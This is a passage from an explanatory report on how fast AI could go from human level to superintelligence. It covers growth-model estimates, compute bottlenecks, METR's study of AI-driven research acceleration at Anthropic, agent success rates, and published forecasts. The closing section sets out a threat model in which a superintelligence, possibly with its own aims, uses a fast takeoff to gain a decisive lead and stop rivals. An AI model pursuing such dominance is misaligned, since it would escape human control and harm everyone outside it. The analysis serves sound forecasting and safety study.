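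Unlimited efficiency might not produce superintelligence either, because almost free AI labour might not help much with skills that a computer can't grade, such as diplomacy. Robin Hanson raises a related doubt in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), arguing that even large, accelerating gains would not transform society soon if they were mostly in mathematics and coding. Estimating r can't settle this dispute, because it is about what A measures.

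### Are ideas getting harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could keep improving at an accelerating rate long enough to leave humans far behind. He regards the idea as an extraordinary claim for which its supporters have offered little evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest essential part limits the whole process, and that hardware will eventually reach physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as with chess programs.

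The point about chess depends on measuring progress in Elo points, and Ord shows that other measures are also reasonable. Thorstad's argument about ideas has better support. For example, Bloom and his co-authors report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the number of researchers needed to keep chips improving has risen 18-fold. This is evidence that β in the equation is above zero. But self-improvement slows down only if β is larger than λ, and the same figures suggest that β is much smaller than λ for chips.

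Suppose chip density doubled every two years for about 45 years, or roughly 22 doublings. Over the same period, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Progress stayed steady in percentage terms, so the growing difficulty, 22β, must have roughly equalled the contribution of the extra researchers, 4.2λ, which makes β about a fifth of λ. If denser chips had supplied a proportional number of AI researchers, r would have been well above 1.

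This calculation doesn't show that chips are about to improve explosively, because chip research also needs laboratories and factories. And the figures are for hardware, whereas the fastest self-improvement would probably be in software. Even so, Thorstad's case has to rest more on bottlenecks than on ideas getting harder to find.

Some economists question whether ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, describes a study by Fort and her co-authors that used more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas per dollar spent on research. But the data include patents, and a firm can file more patents without making more important discoveries.

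The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas study AI itself and find that its progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Using a model of self-improvement, they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find (an effect measured by β), which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Their disagreement with people who expect an explosion is mainly about how large β is, since almost everyone who uses the growth equation already assumes that it is above zero.

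One way to measure its size is to count how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. This number, called the returns to research, equals λ divided by β and is above 1 exactly when r is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates the returns to research by comparing the speed of recent software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several other estimates.

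| Kind of software | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Eth and Davidson's own range for the returns is 1 to 4. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. A small error in the estimated returns could change a prediction of ever faster growth into one of slowing growth.

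### Can thinking replace experiments?

So far, we have assumed that more AI researchers always means more useful research, but they also need chips for their experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers and only enough chips for ten large experiments a month, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting. People who expect this problem to stop self-improvement call it the compute bottleneck.

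How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, a company with too few chips can make up for it with more thought, perhaps by choosing its experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, it can do this only up to a limit. For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and labour and computing matter equally. Ten times as much labour with the same amount of computing would then produce about 1.8 times as much research, and even unlimited labour would only double it.

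In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024, as researchers' wages changed relative to the price of computing. If wages double relative to that price, a company will use about six times as much computing per employee if σ is 2.58, and the same amount as before if σ is zero.

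They got conflicting estimates of σ, depending on how they defined the computing input. When they used computing power itself, σ was 2.58, which suggests that thought can easily replace computing. When they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

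The answers conflict because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on wages. If computing power is the input, they spent a larger share on something that had become cheaper, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. But the leading models grew so quickly that the price of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If experiments are the input, companies spent a larger share on something that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

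The answer depends on whether AI researchers need full-size experiments or can learn enough from small ones, and Whitfill and Wu don't know which is true. They had better data on computing power, but adding the size of the leading models to the calculation changed the result, which should not have happened if computing power were the right input. The figures for experiments rest on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year, and admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. They also had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

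If σ is above 1, an explosion on a fixed number of chips requires λ to be larger than β, as before. If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves. So people who agree about λ and β can still disagree about whether an explosion could happen, because they disagree about σ.

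AI might ease the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If it could predict how a full-size model would behave from a test a thousandth as large, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful tests. But one such improvement would raise the maximum pace of research only once. For research to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn more from the same amount of computing.

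### What if some tasks still need people?

The growth equation also assumes that AI can already do everything human researchers do. Jacky Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models what happens if it can't. In his model, AI handles routine decisions, but people have to say what they want whenever a decision is new to the AI, and they have to check the results. Better AI reduces the human effort needed for each decision, but a project twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. Mistakes also add up, so an AI that gets 99% of steps right has only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error.

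Liang's conclusion depends on the assumption that the share of decisions requiring a person stays fixed. He says AI that learns during a task would be most likely to prove him wrong, and he doesn't try to model AI that pursues its own goals.

Tadepalli lets the human share shrink. He objects to the growth equation because it treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing. He finds that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and that extra progress on one can't make up for too little on the other.

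If AI's efficiency rises much faster than its capability, it will do its own research tasks almost instantly, and research will move at the speed of the people doing the rest. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks and the others are strictly essential, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research output can rise at most tenfold. The limit is higher if doing more of some tasks can partly make up for doing less of others. It is about 370-fold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far this is possible.

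Suppose instead that capability rises quickly but efficiency doesn't improve. AI can soon do nearly every task, but the company still has the same chips and each AI researcher needs the same amount of computing, so the company has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more work. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows down.

Some much lower estimates of the automation needed for explosive growth leave out human bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at just 13% of tasks, but assumes that slow progress on tasks still done by humans never holds back overall progress. With bottlenecks, growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough.

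Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He makes the large simplification that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to better software. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting returns on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

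Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5 times a year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4 times, which gives returns of 1.07. In his model, lowering these returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved.

Tadepalli's inputs are all uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the data are poor. The more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

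He therefore disagrees with people who are more confident, in either direction, mostly about how quickly AI comes to need less computing power to run at a given level of performance. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved fastest, and in none of the fifth where it improved most slowly. Existing estimates of the rate of improvement differ enormously. One, based on the falling price of using AI, implies that software becomes about 3.2 times as efficient each year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well for models of any size, implies a gain of only about 9% a year.

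Tadepalli's model also omits factors that could change the result in either direction. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments, so the compute bottleneck could stop an explosion that his simulations allow. On the other hand, it treats AI that is much better than any human at choosing what to research as merely more efficient. He also says the model is unsuited to a world in which AI does all AI research, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

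### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) breaks the feedback loop into links and multiplies their strengths. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that making AI 1% better speeds up research by 0.8%, and that every 1% of extra research speed makes the next AI 0.75% better. The original 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%. The improvements keep shrinking and add up to 2.5% in total. If each improvement led to a larger one, they would keep growing.

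Cunningham and his co-authors roughly estimate that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), he and Whitfill describe their estimates as very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much improvements in AI speed up the search for better algorithms. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

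The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

These estimates and Tadepalli's, which put self-improvement close to the threshold, can both be right, because the loop could be too weak today and become strong enough later. Cunningham and his co-authors ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli asks whether growth would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued and AI took over more and more tasks.

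A weak loop today gives people little extra time if it is strengthening quickly. A single estimate of its strength can't show how quickly it is changing or prove whether an explosion will happen. Ord shows that whether one happens depends on how returns behave over the whole course of growth, including at levels of ability that no AI has reached. AI companies hold much of the evidence that could narrow the range. METR's note says they have released a good deal of it recently but could release much more, and the paper by Cunningham and his co-authors lists the measurements that would help most.

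## What do measurements and forecasts say about the speed?

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving, how much of its own development it does, and whether either is speeding up. They can't measure takeoff itself, because nobody has seen AI go from human level to superintelligence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic showed METR internal records which suggest that AI is already making AI research much faster. The same autumn, OpenAI published success rates for its research agents, which suggest that AI still fails at most research tasks that would take a person more than a few hours.

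### How long a task can AI finish?

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR gives people and AI the same tasks, plots the AI's success rate against the time people need, and finds where the rate falls to 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original test combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were steps in software work that take a person one to 30 seconds, and the hardest were problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

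The measured horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon matters more for anyone who wants to leave an AI to work unsupervised.

METR has also run short of difficult tasks. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tests couldn't reliably measure anything longer. To test an AI on a month's work, someone has to write a task that long and then either pay experts to do it or guess how long they would take.

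Computers can also mark most of the tasks. METR's original study rated tasks for "messiness", which included unclear goals and irreversible mistakes. AI did worse on messy tasks but improved on them about as quickly as on tidy ones. So the tests may measure the rate of progress fairly well but exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary job.

In November 2026, METR updated its tests to include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading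 philosophical arguments. An AI that ran its own research would need this kind of judgement to decide which experiments were worth doing.

### Has progress sped up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score, so it can compare models that took different tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The single score doesn't show that Astra is ahead in mathematics while Fable 5.1 is ahead in software engineering.

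In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Epoch fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This acceleration doesn't show that AI was improving itself, because people can invent better methods without AI's help. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year.

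OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, the company published how its models' perplexity has changed over time and urged other companies to do the same. Measuring perplexity doesn't require anyone to write or mark tasks, but a model could get better at predicting text without getting much better at research.

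### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These public figures may be out of date, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this question so far.

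METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Three of them had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

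Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and they would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier figure, published in its system card for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

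*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions was distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The same test results can therefore look like a large acceleration or almost none, which is the problem with scales that Ord described.

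Ord himself thinks the scores may show a single jump instead of a lasting change. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for this, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Some of Anthropic's earlier figures support him. AECI had been rising by about 13.6 points a year when Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, putting it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend. But METR found that the newest unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

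The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the main evidence Anthropic let it publish. Tadepalli tried to check the result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

Anthropic's models had also improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The speed-up looks smaller when people compare them with other companies' models. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did.

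### Why does METR credit AI with most of the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2.

METR reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic is using more compute than before, but the amount was already growing before the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but it doubts that they could have kept progress so fast for a year.

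The timing also fits, since progress seems to have sped up in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that they now tried far more ideas. AI was still mostly assisting people, though staff saw early signs of it doing research by itself in several parts of model training.

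Ruling out explanations works only if the list of possible explanations is complete and the evidence against each one is good. Outsiders can't check either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

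ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He defends the redactions partly because the details could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable if METR is right about the danger, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the details secret.

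METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI "dramatically" accelerates the company's progress. Its policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause.

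In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version of that report. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one important indicator stood at 1.97, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more but still found no sustained doubling due to AI.

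METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might cross it imminently, and said in a later filing that it had, based on its present pace and what it expects from its next models. The estimate had moved from just below 2 to about 2, well within the uncertainty, so the change was smaller than the announcement makes it sound.

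### How much faster would researchers have to work?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation to argue that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. She did not work on METR's study or see the hidden evidence.

1. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply one doubling of effective compute a year, making two in total. To reach four a year while computing still supplies one, algorithms have to supply three. Research on algorithms must therefore go three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
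2. Better algorithms require researchers and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the researchers speed up, research output rises with the square root of their work. Researchers must then do four to nine times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need even more help to maintain it, perhaps about ten times as much work as without AI.

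She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The second step strongly affects the answer. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds of research and computing for one-third, researchers would have to do only about three to five times as much work to make research two to three times as fast. The necessary speed-up is also smaller if METR's estimate of the overall acceleration is too high.

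Anthropic's staff give a similar figure. Those using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had said a few months earlier when using Mythos 5. But they answered informal polls with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very weak evidence.

METR has good reasons to distrust such answers. In its early 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up that METR (2026) reported in February, some of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. The real benefit could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the experiment.

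People can also work faster without producing much more value, for example by making extra charts that nobody needs. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Records of output avoid the problem of self-reporting but are hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that AI coding agents have at least doubled how much researchers there get done. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, though AI may write longer programs. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

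### Does faster research mean an intelligence explosion?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's finding much stronger evidence that AI will soon take over AI research than that progress will keep accelerating once it does. In his view, AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster than he had thought. He has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

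He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. METR's results suggest that the link from better AI to labour is much stronger than he had thought. He has changed his mind less about the other two.

If AI labour has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, then the strongest version of the compute bottleneck can't be right, because it holds that extra labour achieves nothing by itself. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, when there is much more AI labour per chip. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case extra labour wouldn't remove the need to build those models.

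### What do OpenAI's agents finish?

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much that direction matters by estimating how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
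|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures discredit forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Those forecasts extrapolate from tests with clear answers, whereas real work is messier. He calculates that between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or well-known forecasts would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published anything as detailed.

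AI agents perform much better on tests than at work. METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for one of Anthropic's models. Several months later, OpenAI's agents were still failing slightly more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The models and tasks were different, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Even so, OpenAI's agents improved quickly. In October they succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

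This is compatible with slow growth in the 80% horizon. If a fifth of tasks, whatever their length, needed information that agents can't get, the agents' success rate would never exceed 80%, however good they became at everything else. An 80% horizon therefore mostly shows how soon a company could leave agents unsupervised. It can stay low while agents save people a great deal of time, because someone can check the work and finish what the agents couldn't.

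OpenAI's researchers value the help. In October, the median researcher used agents that would have cost $2,400 a day at public prices. Researchers also said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing to keep the best coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so this too may be an exaggeration.

### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic's own measure rose faster. The company estimates that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from this that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

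Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and those models might share its researchers' blind spots or overrate work like their own. The figure also measures how much work Claude leads, not how much that work contributes. Tadepalli's model shows that the last tasks that need people can delay everything else, and those tasks may be the hardest to automate.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. In these "shadow evaluations", agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers, so they couldn't have read the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. Two papers are a very small sample, the authors may have been hard on rival versions of their own work, and companies have released better models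 since July. But the failure fits METR's finding that AI does worse when a task requires judgement.

Results are similar for other office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

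### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel doubts that intelligence usually brings power, but he expects AI to become extremely good at AI research quite suddenly. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he compares this jump to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

He thinks the same could happen in AI research because both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas. Both also let AI practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check. For example, if an AI proposes a faster way to train a small model, the company can run it and see whether it is faster. Wherever AI could practise this way, he says, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

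Patel thinks progress would then accelerate sharply. Today's AI works at about ten times human speed, and it could also work through nights and weekends. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

The comparison works best for research with quick, cheap tests, and less well for ideas that a company can check only by training a full-size model. Researchers must also decide which problems matter, as METR's staff did when they judged the tests that AI had designed. Doing 50 times as much work would not produce 50 times as much progress if most of the work had to wait for chips.

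Still, the history of AI mathematics suggests that today's weaknesses may not last. AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet its mathematics scores on Anthropic's index have not been rising much faster than before. Test scores can therefore fail to reflect a sudden improvement in AI's abilities.

### How long would takeoff take?

Forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence range from months to decades. Some of the shortest come from people who have modelled what happens after AI automates AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, argues that hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, making algorithms at least 100,000 times as efficient.

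In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives that December. To forecast takeoff, *AI 2027* estimates how long each stage would take people, then divides by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, a stage that would take people ten years would take less than five months if AI made research 25 times faster. The result depends mostly on those two guesses, and nobody has data on how long human researchers would take to build a superintelligence.

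Surveys of AI researchers suggest a slower takeoff. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. The survey asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

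The group asked some of the 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey about an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. A small majority gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier answers, because people may expect technological progress to speed up without expecting machines to become vastly better at every profession.

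After METR's report, several people gave new forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, said the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Cotra says a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

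| Forecast | Counting from | Counting to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Human-level AI | AI greatly surpasses human professionals | Probably under a year |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI can automate AI research | A decade's progress in algorithms | A year or less |
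| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI matches the best programmers | Superintelligence | Nine months |
| Greenblatt, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One to two years |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One-in-three chance within a year |

These estimates are not comparable because they start from different points. Greenblatt and Shlegeris forecast a date, so their estimates include whatever time is left before human-level AI. A forecast of superintelligence in two years is consistent with a takeoff that lasts two weeks or one that has already begun. *AI 2027* starts counting when AI can program, which may be well before it can do everything else. The 2022 survey starts much later, when machines have already surpassed people at every task, but its respondents still expected progress to take longer.

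The forecasters also know different things. Respondents in 2022 had not seen ChatGPT, which came out later that year, and publishing a machine-learning paper doesn't make someone good at forecasting. People who build detailed models of takeoff have thought about it for longer, but many work on the subject because they already expected a fast takeoff.

More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a joint paper in September 2026. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months, but they avoided predicting how long takeoff would last. An AI that could automate such projects might still need years to become superintelligent if research got harder quickly enough.

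*AI 2027* predicted that AI would not double the pace of progress until early 2027, so METR's finding would put Anthropic a few months ahead of that forecast. Progress is well behind the forecast by Naam's measure, which is the length of real research tasks that agents can reliably finish. Both measures could be right if AI is helping researchers more than expected but replacing them less. In that case, people would still do some of the work in each cycle of the loop, and could slow it by doing less.

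## How does the speed of takeoff affect the chance of dominance?

Today, a company whose AI is six months ahead of its rivals' has a somewhat better product. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in those six months, the company would have a superintelligence while its rivals had only human-level AI. A takeoff that fast would also leave governments little time to respond. But the AI would have had little time to gain influence, and a superintelligence that appeared next year would have few robots to control and few institutions that depended on it.

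### From a fast takeoff to a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to go through a fast takeoff would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all opposition combined. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Takeoff will be fast.
2. The leading project's head start will be longer than takeoff itself.
3. Its methods will not reach its rivals before it finishes.
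4. A superintelligence could defeat everyone who lacked one, even if they joined forces.
5. The superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, would use the lead to stop anyone else from catching up.

Without the last premise, the lead might only be temporary.

The first premise rests partly on Bostrom's expectation, described earlier, that research effort will jump once AI does most of the research. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, he also expects AI to become easier to improve. The notes express doubt that the argument holds, and the evidence on self-improvement is still inconclusive.

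The size of the leader's head start is easier to check. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Several companies would therefore go through a three-year takeoff at nearly the same time, while a three-week takeoff would probably be over before the second company began.

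Rivals can also catch up by hiring the leader's staff, working out its methods or stealing its model. Theft could eliminate the lead at once, though the thief would need enough chips to run the model. Spying and recruiting take time, so they are less likely to help rivals catch up if takeoff is very short.

It is much less clear that a superintelligence could defeat everyone else, or that its owner would try. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another world war. An AI with its own aims might not share their reluctance, but unlike the United States, it would start without a military.

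### What is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, and each company's software becomes three times as efficient every year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, gives about this rate for training algorithms. If one company is six months behind, its software is less efficient by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7.

Suppose the leader automates its research and its software starts to improve ten times as fast, while the rival's improves at the old rate. In the next six months the leader makes five years of progress, which multiplies its efficiency by 3^5, or 243. The rival spends those six months reaching the point where the leader was when it automated its research, so it is still six months behind but now trails by a factor of 243 in efficiency.

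| Leader's head start | Gap at today's pace | Gap after the leader sprints for as long as its head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 243 |
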